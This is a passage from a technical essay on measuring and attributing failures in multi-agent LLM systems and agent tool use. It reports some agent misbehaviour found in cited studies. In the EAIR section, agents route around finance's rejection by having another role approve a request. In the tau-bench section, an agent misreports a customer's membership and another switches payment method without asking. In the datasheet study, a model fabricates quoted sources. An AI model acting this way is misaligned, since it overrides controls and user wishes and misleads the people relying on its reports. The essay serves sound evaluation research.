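Inputs can also be correct but harder to use. A retrieval agent may send the right sales total in the middle of a long report, while the separate test gave the analysis agent only the total. For agents that use stored information, *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) treats the error rate on clean material as a lower bound on the real error rate, since the rest of the agent's context can cause further errors.

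The instructions may differ too. In *APIFlow-Bench*, there were 18 chains out of 226 that no model ever passed, although reference solutions did. Each subtask had its own instructions when tested separately, but the chain's instructions condensed the job into a single goal, and in these 18 chains they left out intermediate steps that the grader checked. Wan and colleagues don't determine whether the missing instructions or the models' limits caused the failures. A component's result on a separate test with full instructions is weak evidence of how it will do with condensed ones.

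*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) also found that success in separate tests did not carry over to the full pipeline. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 could do the final statistical comparison as a separate task, but never succeeded at it in the full pipeline. They also did worse there on some earlier stages that they usually passed when tested separately. The final stage depended on the results of all the others, so we can't count all of its failures as interaction failures.

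A next step is to retest the components on real inputs, after correcting any errors from earlier components. If the three failure rates rise to, say, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.12, their sum becomes 0.35 and the excess disappears. If the rates hardly change, interaction failure becomes the more likely explanation, though finding its cause requires an experiment.

### Net and gross compositional error

Interaction failures can occur even when a system fails no more often than its components' error rates predict, because agents also correct one another's mistakes. For example, a writing agent that notices an implausible total and asks for a new one can save a run that would otherwise have failed. Enough of these corrections can offset all the failures that interactions cause.

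Let C be the share of runs in which at least one component fails, and R the share that succeed despite such a failure. Let I be the share that fail although every component passes its own test. The system's failure rate S is then

$$S = C - R + I \qquad \text{so} \qquad S - C = I - R$$

I is the gross compositional error rate, the one that matches the definition of interaction failure. I − R is the net rate, which shows whether the system fails more or less often than its components' failures alone would suggest. A user may care mainly about the system's total failure rate, but an engineer looking for faults between agents needs the gross rate.

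The two can even have opposite signs. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging-101*, tested models on 57 scientific imaging tasks, such as reconstructing an MRI scan from raw measurements. They tested the plan, the individual program functions and the complete program separately. The results for Claude 4.6 Opus were:

| | Complete program succeeds | Complete program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and functions all pass | 5 | 2 |
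| Plan or a function fails | 12 | 38 |

If the plan and the functions count as the components, C is 50/57 (88%) and the system's failure rate is 40/57 (70%), so the net rate is −10/57, or about −18 percentage points. The gross rate is 2/57 (3.5%). The researchers attribute the two failures to fitting the parts together, which requires data shapes, variable names and interfaces to be consistent across several files. These two failures don't show up in the net rate because the 12 rescues outnumber them.

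These figures are rough. The model wrote new code for the complete program, so a function that passed its separate test may have contained an error in the new version. The tests of individual functions were also very strict, so some of the 12 rescues may have involved code that was already good enough.

A system can also succeed without correcting an error. In one task, error messages and poor image scores helped the model repair its code. But in another, its plan did not model how a black hole's image changes over time, and the program passed anyway because the test images changed so slowly. A faster sequence might well have exposed the mistake.

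A majority vote can hide many component failures. In the experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues, at least one of the three models failed in 37 of 90 runs, but the vote gave a wrong answer only once. In that run, a server error had removed Gemini's answer. The rule for a missing answer required the two remaining models to agree, and one of them had missed a warning, so a mistake that the vote would normally have hidden became a system failure. GPT-5-mini made no errors, so the vote did no better than the best single model.

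Rescues can also mislead operators about how much they depend on the checking agent. Azevedo (2026) calls this masking in *Minimal Oversight*. In the paper's worked example, an agent is right about 67% of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, so 90% of the delivered work is correct. Operators who see only the 90% may decide that the agent no longer needs a reviewer, but without one the rate would fall to 67%.

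*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says it is an open question when interactions between agents amplify errors and when they dampen them. A net rate can't answer this, because a system with few failures and few rescues can have the same net rate as one with many of both. For each run, evaluators need to record whether each component failed and whether the system did.

If the system's failure rate exceeds the sum of its components' failure rates, rescues make the unexplained excess larger. Suppose agents rescue 5% of the company's runs. The components' own failures can then account for at most 0.23 − 0.05 = 0.18 of the observed 0.35 failure rate. If the components' separate failure rates still hold in use, the gross compositional error rate is at least 0.35 − 0.18 = 0.17.

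## Which experiments separate interaction failures from component failures?

The company's system fails in 35% of runs, and its agents' separate failure rates can account for at most 23 percentage points of that. To find out where the rest comes from, the engineers have to use attribution by intervention, which means running the same tasks with one thing changed and comparing the outcomes with those of unchanged runs. Reading the traces of failed runs is no substitute. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label assigned after reading a transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that occurred alongside it.

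Engineers have to compare corrected runs with reruns that keep the original brief, because agents' results vary between attempts at the same task. Suppose they correct the brief in ten failed runs and six then succeed. If the system fails at random on 35% of attempts at any task, six or seven of the ten would have succeeded on a second attempt with the original brief.

### Changing a message, an agent or the whole team

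| What the evaluator changes | What a better outcome suggests | What the change may disturb |
|---|---|---|
| A brief or tool result, replaced by a correct one | Errors in that message cause some failures | The correct version may also be clearer than anything the system produces |
| One agent, swapped for another | The outcome depends on who does that job | The new agent may make up for other agents' errors |
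| One step of a recorded run, with all later steps rerun | The run could still have succeeded from that step | Later steps also vary by chance, and the restored state may differ from the original |
| The whole team, replaced by a single agent with the same information and budget | Dividing the work has a cost | The instructions, the order of work and the length of the context all change |

Suppose a person corrects every brief against the specification before the retrieval agent sees it, and failures fall from 35% to 25%. Faulty briefs then cause about ten percentage points of the failure rate, at least with the current retrieval agent. This traces those failures to the handoff, but engineers have to compare the old briefs with the specification to tell whether they are component or interaction failures. If the briefs left out requirements, the orchestrator made component errors. But the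 briefs may instead have asked for "the third quarter", meaning July to September, while the retrieval agent counts quarters from April, when the financial year starts. Each agent may then pass its own tests, and the failures are interaction failures.

Correcting tool results works the same way, but an evaluator can only find causes among what she is prepared to change. Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, simulated problem payments in which messages between financial systems could arrive late or not at all. Planted message faults caused the loss in 365 of 545 episodes. A method that could change only the agent's actions attributed all 365 losses to the agent, because it had no representation of messages. Correcting the actions it identified recovered none of the money. Sharma's agents were fixed programs, so the amounts are weak evidence about language models, but a team that tries stronger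 models and never tries better briefs will likewise miss failures caused by the briefs.

If the failure rate falls after a stronger agent is swapped in, that doesn't necessarily mean the old agent was at fault. For example, a stronger retrieval agent may notice that the brief doesn't mention returns and ask about them, which lowers the failure rate even though the old agent had followed its brief perfectly. Engineers should therefore also compare the two agents on correct briefs.

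Results also depend on the kind of swap. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested removing agents from teams, giving them a different model, and giving them an optimised prompt. On a planning benchmark based on Minecraft, removing agents from orchestrator-led teams made a few look essential, since little works without an orchestrator. Changing the agents' models spread the importance much more evenly. Lu and colleagues also asked an LLM judge to predict what would happen without each agent. The predictions disagreed with real reruns in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the judge predicted success where the system failed.

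A fair comparison between a multi-agent system and a single agent requires giving both the same model, documents, tools and total budget. *Lost in Delegation* came close to meeting these conditions, except in how it split the search budget. Even a fair comparison measures only the net effect of dividing the work, including any benefits, so it doesn't show at which handoff something went wrong.

### Replaying a run from one step

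*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) points out that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the one that determined it. Replay is meant to find the earlier step. *CausalFlow* (2026) keeps a failed run up to a chosen step, replaces that step and reruns the rest. An LLM proposes several corrected versions of the step, and the method attributes the failure to that step if at least one version leads to success. More proposals mean more chances to succeed by luck. If a rerun has a 30% chance of success whatever happens at that step, five attempts will produce at least one success 83% of the time.

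Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, accounts for chance by having the model repeat the same decision many times, with nothing changed, and recording how often the run still fails. The evaluator can also force a different action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch models from that step on. Repeating an early decision also repeats every later one, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference to how often the run fails. Shah tested the method on synthetic examples with known causes, so its accuracy on real teams of agents is unknown.

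C3, which the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes, is a useful variant for testing briefs. The evaluator fixes the history up to a decision, samples alternative messages from one agent and compares what follows. The company's engineers could stop a run just before the orchestrator writes its brief, sample 20 briefs and continue the run several times from each. If the runs fail far more often with some briefs than with others, the wording of the brief affects the outcome.

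All of this depends on restoring the run accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, then continued from each one with a fixed program and no language model. Restored copies of the same state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original run.

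None of these differences changed the final grade, so checking only outcomes would have missed them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want evaluators to first replay runs unedited and report how often the result matches the original. An exact match may be impossible with models that run on a provider's servers, in which case the evaluator has to show that restored and original runs fail at similar rates.

### Corrections that would not occur in practice

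One objection to these experiments is that they give agents inputs the real system would never produce. A brief written by an expert may be so clear that it also prevents the retrieval agent's own mistakes, which would lead engineers to attribute too many failures to the orchestrator. Adding only the missing requirement to the orchestrator's own brief is a better test. Engineers can also run a placebo edit, which adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead. If the placebo lowers the failure rate just as much, the improvement did not come from supplying the missing requirement.

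A correction can also contradict the state of the agents' environment. Suppose the retrieval agent has saved gross sales to a shared file and reported the same figure to the analysis agent. If the engineers correct the report but not the file, the analysis agent faces a conflict that the correction created. They should correct both, or restart the run from a point before the retrieval agent wrote the file.

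Even with these precautions, a corrected input is not typical. The experiment can still show that the handoff matters, but the size of the gain is only a guide to what a practical repair would achieve, because even a better orchestrator will not write perfect briefs every time.

### A correct brief and a stronger agent

Suppose the engineers use a factorial design, which tests every combination of two changes: correct briefs and a stronger retrieval agent. The table gives the failure rates.

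| | Current agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's own brief | 35% | 27% |
| Correct brief | 25% | 10% |

The correct brief alone gains 10 points and the stronger agent alone gains 8. If the gains were additive, the two changes together would gain 18 points and leave a failure rate of 17%. Together they gain 25, so 7 points appear only when the engineers make both changes.

The 7 points are not the share of interaction failures. A run adds to this surplus when two faults are each enough to spoil it. For example, if the brief omits returns and the agent also forgets a product, correcting either fault alone leaves the total wrong. A run subtracts from the surplus when the failure needs both faults. In the double currency conversion, changing either agent would fix the run, so each of the separate gains would include it, while the joint gain would count it only once.

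Let b be the percentage of runs that need both changes and e the percentage that either change would fix. If no change ever spoils a run that would have succeeded, then

$$25 = 10 + 8 - e + b \qquad \text{so} \qquad b - e = 7$$

At least 7% of runs therefore needed both changes. Since e can be anything from 0 to 8, the true figure may be as high as 15%. Failures like the double conversion are counted in e, and we can't tell from the four rates how many there are.

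Sharma planted both kinds of failure. Correcting one message at a time identified the cause in all 126 episodes where two faults did harm only together. It failed in all 70 episodes where either fault alone was enough to cause harm, because no single correction made a difference.

### Sharing the credit

Managers may still want to know how much of the 25-point gain to credit to each change. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each change's gain over every order in which the engineers could make the changes.

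| Order | Points gained by the brief | Points gained by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brief first | 35 − 25 = 10 | 25 − 10 = 15 |
| Agent first | 27 − 10 = 17 | 35 − 27 = 8 |
| Average | 13.5 | 11.5 |

The two averages add up to 25. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sets out the four rules behind the method. The parts must add up to the total, equal contributors must get equal parts, and a contributor that never makes a difference must get nothing. If an evaluator combines two measures of success, the credit must also combine in the same way. The Shapley value is the only split that obeys all four rules.

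That makes it a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but it doesn't identify the cause. Each change gets half of the 7-point surplus because of the convention's rules, not because of anything in the failure rates. Two faults would split the blame equally whether each could spoil a run alone or they did harm only together, even though the engineers would repair these two cases differently.

The split also doesn't predict how much a repair will achieve. Correcting the briefs gains 10 points if the company keeps its current agent and 17 if it has already replaced it. The 13.5 points in the split is the average of these gains, not the result of either repair. If the company can make only one change, the relevant comparison is between the 10 points from correcting the briefs and the 8 from replacing the agent.

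### Delegation or a weaker delegate?

Control arms are extra sets of runs that each rule out one explanation. They can prevent an evaluator from blaming delegation for a component's weakness. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had orchestrators answer questions from a collection of files that included misleading material. The researchers used two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and a simple system of their own. The table gives the number of wrong answers in the comparisons that included a delegate as strong as the orchestrator.

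| System | Orchestrator reads alone | Equally strong delegate reads | Weaker delegate reads | Weaker agent reads alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first test | 1 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 22 of 180 |
| Claude Code, second test | 1 of 180 | 0 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 136 of 180 |
| Codex | 0 of 180 | 1 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 58 of 180 |
| Researchers' own system | 0 of 540 | 11 of 540 | 553 of 900 | not tested |

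Delegation itself is unlikely to cause the errors, because they almost disappear with an equally strong delegate even though the handoff is still there. A second control kept the weaker delegate but used unaltered files, and neither commercial product then gave a wrong answer in 180 questions, so the answers were not being lost through the handoff alone. An evaluator who had only the first and third columns of figures would miss this and conclude that delegation causes the errors.

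In the third control, Wang and Mannby gave the delegate the original question word for word. An orchestrator that reads the files itself has to choose between two answers, but when it delegates, its brief may ask only for a summary of the files. They could run this control only in their own system, so the orchestrators' briefs may still have contributed to the errors in Claude Code and Codex.

The weaker delegate best explains most of the difference, but not all of it. In the first Claude Code test, the team's error rate was almost the same as the weaker agent's, yet the team failed on only 5 of the 22 questions that agent had got wrong alone, and on 15 others. Some of this mismatch is chance, since repeated runs of the same question disagreed 13.0% of the time. How a report arrives also matters. Models adopted the same wrong report in 102 of 120 cases when it came as a subagent's result,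 but in 18 of 39 when it came as a message from another agent.

### What EAIR measured and repaired

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive of these experiments, which ran ten models on each of five simulated workflows of ordinary office work. Every workflow has a rule that the agents should jointly preserve.

| Workflow | What counts as a failure | Failed runs | Rate (95% interval) |
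|---|---|---|---|
| Customer compensation | Payments that are each permitted exceed a shared cap together | 47 of 60 | 78.3% (66.4–86.9) |
| Outage review | A reviewer publishes the wrong cause after a powerful vice-president has named one | 45 of 120 | 37.5% (29.4–46.4) |
| Discount request | An email misstates whether the discount was approved or submitted for approval | 38 of 150 | 25.3% (19.0–32.8) |
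| Confidential records | Restricted information reaches an employee who may not see it | 70 of 90 | 77.8% (68.2–85.1) |
| Contract review | The contract doesn't go to the only reviewer with access to company policy | 149 of 240 | 62.1% (55.8–68.0) |

The denominator for each rate is the number of runs in which that failure could occur and the evaluators could judge it. For the outage review, that is 120 of the 480 runs, those with a powerful vice-president. The choice of denominator can change a rate a great deal. In the discount workflow, agents caught an error before it reached the customer in 60 runs, which is 62.5% of the 96 runs that contained an error but 40% of all 150 runs.

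EAIR counts an interaction failure when a handoff or other contact between agents contributes to breaking the rule and the trace contains evidence of it. The agents don't have to pass separate tests first, so these rates are not compositional error rates. In 33 of the 48 runs that exceeded the compensation cap, the agent whose payment crossed it could already see the earlier total, so many evaluators would call those component failures. The workflows also contain deliberate weaknesses, so the rates don't predict how often ordinary offices would have these problems.

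The comparisons between matched configurations are better evidence about causes. In the outage review, every reviewer heard the same false claim that an outside vendor was to blame, and only the person making it changed. Reviewers publicly blamed the vendor in 20.0% of runs when the claim came from the powerful vice-president and in 1.7% when it came from an intern.

A smaller factorial experiment then separated the vice-president's title from the power to affect the reviewer's staffing and evaluation. Power raised the error rate from 25% to 50% for a vice-president and from 33% to 58% for an engineer. Both increases were 25 points, so combining title and power had no additional effect. With only 12 runs per cell, this is weak evidence. Among 24 matched pairs, power made the result worse in seven and better in one, and a split at least that uneven would occur 7% of the time if power had no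 effect.

The contract workflow comes closest to separating a component from its surroundings, because Ma and colleagues also tested each reviewer alone, without competition or time pressure. This measured each reviewer's ability independently of the orchestrator's choice. When they removed the deadline pressure from the orchestrator's instructions, misdirected contracts fell from 23 of 30 to 6 of 30, and detection of the most important defect rose by 33 points, although the reviewers' instructions had not changed.

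An LLM auditor read 100 new traces to diagnose failures, and 44 of the traces contained the failure their workflows were designed to produce. It found a problem in all 44, but also in 33 of the other 56. Ma and colleagues checked four of those 33 and found a genuine fault of another kind in each, so not all 33 were false alarms. Still, operators using such an auditor would have 77 reports to check for every 100 runs.

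Other AI agents then repaired the workflows, for example by checking each compensation payment against the customer's running total. The original failure recurred in 3 of 100 new runs, 20 per repaired workflow (95% interval 1.0% to 8.5%), always in the discount workflow. This result is encouraging because the repairs were real interventions, but it doesn't establish that the agents themselves were sound, since a good safeguard also catches component errors.

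The 3% is not directly comparable with the earlier rates, because GPT-5.6 Sol ran all the repaired workflows and had broken the compensation rule in only 2 of its 6 earlier runs. In the contract workflow, every test contract was defective and the system correctly escalated all 20, so the test doesn't show whether it would also escalate a sound contract. New audits found 30 further problems. In the compensation workflow, some agents got around finance's rejection of a request by having another role approve it.

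### Chance and the cost of every combination

Large experiments are expensive, and small ones can easily mistake chance for an effect. For the company's four failure rates, with n independent runs in each cell, the standard error of the 7-point surplus is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65 + 0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.27 \times 0.73 + 0.10 \times 0.90}{n}}$$

With 100 runs per cell, the standard error is about 8.4 points, so the 95% interval for the 7-point surplus runs from roughly −9 to 23 and the surplus could easily be noise. Excluding zero from the interval around a 7-point estimate would take about 550 runs per cell, or 2,200 in total. The 10-point gain from correct briefs alone needs only about 160 per cell. Using the same tasks in every cell usually reduces these numbers because differences in difficulty cancel out.

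Each additional change doubles the number of combinations to test, so five changes make 32. Changing one thing at a time needs only six sets of runs, including the baseline. Lu and colleagues found that this approach identified the most important agents about as well as methods that test many combinations, using between a twelfth and a half of the resources. But it would miss every case like the 70 in which Sharma planted two faults that were each enough to cause a failure.

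A reasonable compromise for testing five changes is to do 12 sets of runs: the baseline, each change alone, all five together, and all but one, leaving out each change in turn. The last group reveals faults that testing one change at a time misses. If a bad brief and another fault are each enough to cause failures, correcting the brief alone will appear useless, but the failures will return when the brief is the only thing left uncorrected.

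## How should failures between an agent and its tools be counted?

The company's engineers also need to count failures that occur when an agent calls a tool. These calls are easier to judge than handoffs between agents because a tool usually comes with documentation of its inputs and outputs. An evaluator can check both the agent's call and the tool's result against this documentation. The main difficulty is that the documentation is often incomplete.

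### One call in five stages

To convert €10 million into dollars, the analysis agent selects the currency tool and supplies the amount and the two currencies as arguments. The tool executes the call and returns a result or an error message. The agent then has to interpret the result correctly, for instance as dollars, not euros. If it gets an error, it can try to recover by repeating the call or finding the rate elsewhere.

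Suppose each of n runs needs one such call. The agent picks the right tool in n_s runs, and in n_a of those it also supplies the right arguments. The tool returns a result in n_e of those. In the other f runs the call fails, but the agent still reaches the right answer in r of them. Then

$$\text{selection accuracy} = \frac{n_s}{n} \qquad \text{argument accuracy} = \frac{n_a}{n_s}$$

$$\text{execution success} = \frac{n_e}{n_a} \qquad \text{recovery rate} = \frac{r}{f}$$

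For 100 runs, the figures might look like this:

| Stage | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: the agent picks the currency tool | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| Arguments: the amount and currencies are right | 90 of 95 | 94.7% |
| Execution: the tool returns a result | 81 of 90 | 90% |
| Interpretation: the agent uses the result correctly | 78 of 81 | 96.3% |
| Recovery: the run succeeds after a failed call | 6 of 9 | 66.7% |

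The system succeeds in 84 runs, 78 without an error and 6 after recovering from one. Execution has the lowest success rate of the first four stages, but a perfect tool would add only about three successful runs because the agent already recovers from most execution errors. Perfect selection or perfect arguments would each add between four and five.

Published rates use different denominators. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives formulas for selection, arguments, execution and recovery, and calculates argument accuracy and execution success over all calls. *JTPRO* (2026) scores arguments only where the agent chose the right tool. A faulty call, such as one that asks for yen instead of dollars, can still run without an error. If the ten faulty calls in the example also did so, execution success over all calls would be 91%.

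Scoring tool choices against one intended sequence may penalise other valid routes, as with reference plans for delegation. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own count of wrong tools.

Recovery from a mistake can even be impossible to observe. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), models made chains of up to eight calls, each using the previous result. After a mistake, the model had the wrong number and could not work out the right one, because the tools' formulas contained constants it was not given. When the researchers compared each call with a fixed reference, none of 580 wrong steps was followed by a correct one. A model that corrected itself 20% of the time would have produced the same data as one that never did.

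Noorain and colleagues therefore also judged each call by whether it was right for the number the model actually had. Under this rule, an earlier mistake lowered the chance of a correct call by about 15% for one model and 32% for another. Both estimates have wide intervals, but the scoring rule no longer determines the result in advance.

### A rule based on the documentation

Stage rates show where a call went wrong, but an evaluator who wants a compositional error rate also has to separate component failures from interaction failures. A simple rule does this:

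- If the tool breaks its documented behaviour, the failure is a component failure of the tool.
- If the agent's call, or its use of the result, breaks the documentation, the failure is a component failure of the agent.
- If both follow the documentation and the result is still wrong, the failure is an interaction failure.

If the agent and the tool both violate the tool's documentation, the evaluator records a component failure for each. A tool that returns a documented error message is following its documentation, so the evaluator then assesses how the agent responds to the error.

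The first two parts come from design by contract, an approach to reliable software that Meyer (1992) presented in *Applying "Design by Contract"*. According to a tutorial from Eiffel Software, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and a broken postcondition is a bug in the called routine. The tutorial applies contracts only between software modules and leaves bad input from users to ordinary checks. An LLM agent can be as error-prone as a human user, so a tool should check its inputs even when a bad call would count as the agent's failure.

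Now suppose that the currency tool only returns a rate and the analysis agent does the multiplication. The tool returns 0.909, the number of euros per dollar. The agent multiplies €10 million by 0.909, and the summary gives $9.09 million instead of $11 million. The classification depends on how the documentation describes the result:

| Documentation | Classification |
|---|---|
| "Returns dollars per euro" | Component failure of the tool, which returned euros per dollar |
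| "Returns euros per dollar" | Component failure of the agent, which should have divided |
| "Returns the exchange rate" | Interaction failure |

In the last case, each side can pass its own test. The tool returns a correct rate, and the agent gets the right answer with a test tool that gives dollars per euro. The ambiguity is realistic, since official tables mix the two directions. The Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2024) lists 1.3752 Canadian dollars per US dollar for 17 June 2024, but 1.0723 US dollars per euro. Only an asterisk next to the euro's entry marks the difference, so a tool that copied the numbers without the asterisks would create this problem.

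### What if the documentation is incomplete?

One objection is that the agent and the tool behave identically in all three rows of the table. A company could therefore change its compositional error rate by editing a sentence, and a tool's developer could avoid blame by documenting as little as possible.

Gaps in tool documentation are common enough to matter. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It found 3,449 cases of wrong parameter meanings and 3,093 of missing descriptions of return values. Descriptions can also fail to match the code, which *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) attributes partly to ordinary documentation drift.

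Many of the resulting failures look like successes. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) confirmed 91 cases among 15 scientific tools in which a call seemed to work but information was missing or misleading and nothing warned the agent. In one, a database's programming interface returned an empty field for an organism that the database's website displayed. Singh and colleagues traced 52 cases to the databases' programming interfaces and 25 to the wrapper software that connects them to agents. Few began with an agent misreading a good result. However, the researchers looked for candidates by comparing websites, interfaces and wrappers, a method more likely to find faults in the tools than in the agents.

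Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, tested the effect of changing only the wording of a tool's output. In a research assistant for a historical archive, a search tool fetched at most 20 documents and then reported "Found 20 document(s)", even for a year with 4,772 matches. Jeffries gave three models the same search results with the original wording and with a repaired version. The table gives the share of answers that contained an unsupported claim, with 120 answers per cell.

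| What the original wording left out | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a document the search covered | 100% | 8% |
| How many documents matched | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Whether an ID belonged to a document or a scan | 100% | 94% |

The repaired wording also told the agents how to handle some of the information, so disclosure may not account for the whole improvement. But the tools found the same results in both versions, so a stronger search tool would not have helped.

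Better documentation prevented most failures of the other three kinds, but it mostly just changed how the document ID failures should be classified. Users asked for a scan's ID, which the output did not contain, and the agents gave them a document's ID even when the output labelled it as one. An evaluator could reasonably call this an interaction failure under the original wording, but it is the agent's component failure under the repaired wording.

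An LLM judge that sees only the tool's output is missing the same information as the agent. For the first three kinds of omission, Jeffries showed judges false answers next to the tool's output. The judges accepted the answers in all 90 verdicts when the output had its original wording and rejected them in all 90 when it had the repaired wording.

The objection limits the rule but isn't a reason to abandon it, because the classification still helps evaluators identify the repair. For the currency tool, that is one more sentence of documentation. As with the list of requirements, evaluators should settle on one version of the documentation before the runs, and they should record which missing statement caused each interaction failure. Rates will still be hard to compare between tools with very different documentation. *AI Agent Systems* calls for explicit tool contracts, with conditions to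 check before and after each call, which would leave fewer disputed cases.

### Successes that broke procedure

These counts all start from a wrong result, but an agent can also mishandle a tool in a run that the benchmark records as a success. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such runs in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Their procedure-aware evaluation assesses usefulness, efficiency, interaction quality and procedural integrity. It also compares the agent's actions and messages with the company's policy and the data the tools returned.

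A recorded success keeps its status only if the agent passes six checks:

- It followed the policy.
- It described the policy accurately.
- It reported the tools' data accurately.
- Its claims about its actions matched what it did.
- It respected the user's wishes.
- It answered the user's questions.

| Model | Shop: recorded successes | Shop: all checks passed | Airline: recorded successes | Airline: all checks passed |
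|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Agents broke procedure in 27% to 78% of the recorded successes, depending on the model and the setting. Applying the checks also reversed the ranking of Kimi and Mistral on the shop's tasks. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop's tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% when every check also had to pass each time.

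In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular", and transferred her to a human colleague with a note that described her as a Gold member. The benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged, so it recorded a success. Under the documentation rule, this counts as a component failure by the agent, because the tool returned the right data and the agent misreported it.

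In another run, the customer asked Kimi to use a travel certificate for a flight change. The tool rejected the certificate, and Kimi switched to the customer's gift card without asking. This would count as a successful recovery in the recovery rate, although a customer might not consider it one.

GPT-5 also performed the semantic checks, including those on its own runs. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the flags for each model. This is good evidence that the flagged violations were real, but it doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. The checks also treat every violation as equally disqualifying, whether the agent misstated a baggage rule or charged the wrong card.

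Some of the faults were in the benchmark. Cao and colleagues describe a simulated customer with a family emergency who wanted to cancel or change a ticket that allowed neither. GPT-5 correctly refused, then offered a new booking, which the policy permitted. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking.

This case contains three faults. The task definition left out the legitimate option of making a new booking. The scoring rules contradicted each other, since the written assertions protected only the old reservation but the database check penalised any change. The run also counted as a success only because the simulator stopped it early. If the agent had made the booking the customer wanted, the benchmark would have recorded a failure.

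### Right answers without the tool

An agent can return a correct result without using its tool, by remembering the answer, guessing it, or finding it in the prompt. Suppose an agent calls the currency tool in 80% of runs and is right in 95% of those. In the other 20% it relies on a remembered rate and is right 60% of the time. It gets 88% of all runs right (0.76 + 0.12), but about 14% of its right answers come from the remembered rate. Those answers will become wrong when the exchange rate changes.

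Ye and Lin (2026) describe an extreme case in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*. At the chipmaker Infineon, they tested models that extract values from the datasheets of electronic components. One, a Qwen model, gave values that matched the datasheets without making any tool calls, and it made up the source text it quoted. They call such a match "fidelity", which is narrower than delegation fidelity because it covers only the value and its stated conditions.

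The cause was a setting that required answers in a fixed format. With Anthropic's models it applied only to the final answer, but on the server that ran Qwen it applied from the first token and made tool calls impossible. Ye and Lin's rubric for failed runs attributes a missing tool call to the agent's reasoning, which would have been unfair here. If the setting's documentation didn't mention this effect, the documentation rule would attribute the failure to an interaction between the setting and the server.

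The benchmark has 37 claims, 25 about three components and 12 about a fourth. A log records every tool call, and a detector checks the runs whose value matches the datasheet. It flags a run if the agent never opened any part of the datasheet, or if the agent opened it but used neither the text search nor the table extractor, the tools it would need for a second look.

The detector flagged none of 207 ordinary runs with correct values. It was guaranteed to flag all 50 runs in which the researchers had planted a fault, because they planted the faults by withholding the tools that its rules check for. The lack of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the 207 runs cover only 25 claims. Counted by claim, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11%.

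A tool call in the log doesn't prove that the answer came from the right source, either. In 50 further runs, the tools returned text from a different component's datasheet. Six of those runs produced an answer, all of them wrong, with the same pattern of tool calls as a run that received the right datasheet. Checking whether the quoted text appeared in the intended datasheet caught all six. An agent can also take a real number from the right files and misattribute it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found that most unsupported numbers in papers by AI research agents were real values that the agents had attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run.

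As with the sales database, changing the source between runs is a better test. The company's engineers could set the test tool's rate to an unlikely 1.37 dollars per euro and check that the summary gives $13.7 million. An agent that relied on a remembered rate of 1.10 would still give $11 million. This test doesn't check whether the source itself is right. Ye and Lin also tried to check the datasheets' claims against physical measurements, but their apparatus could test only 2 of the 37.

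## What kinds of failure arise between agents, and how do they spread?

Agents rarely come with documentation of what they accept and return, so a failed handoff is harder to classify than a failed tool call. Researchers have instead read many traces and sorted the faults they found. These lists are useful, but a fault in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure, and many faults that appear in conversations between agents are really component failures.

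### Fourteen labels for a trace

The best-known taxonomy of multi-agent failures is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It groups 14 failure modes into three categories.

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, disobeying the role specification, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
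| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or not at all, checking incorrectly |

Cemri and colleagues developed the categories from a close reading of 150 traces and then built an LLM judge that applies them. Their published dataset has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven frameworks. Agreement between the human annotators was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, which matters here because most labels don't apply to most traces. If two annotators agree on 97% of labels and would agree on 75% by chance, then

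$$\kappa = \frac{0.97-0.75}{1-0.75} = 0.88$$

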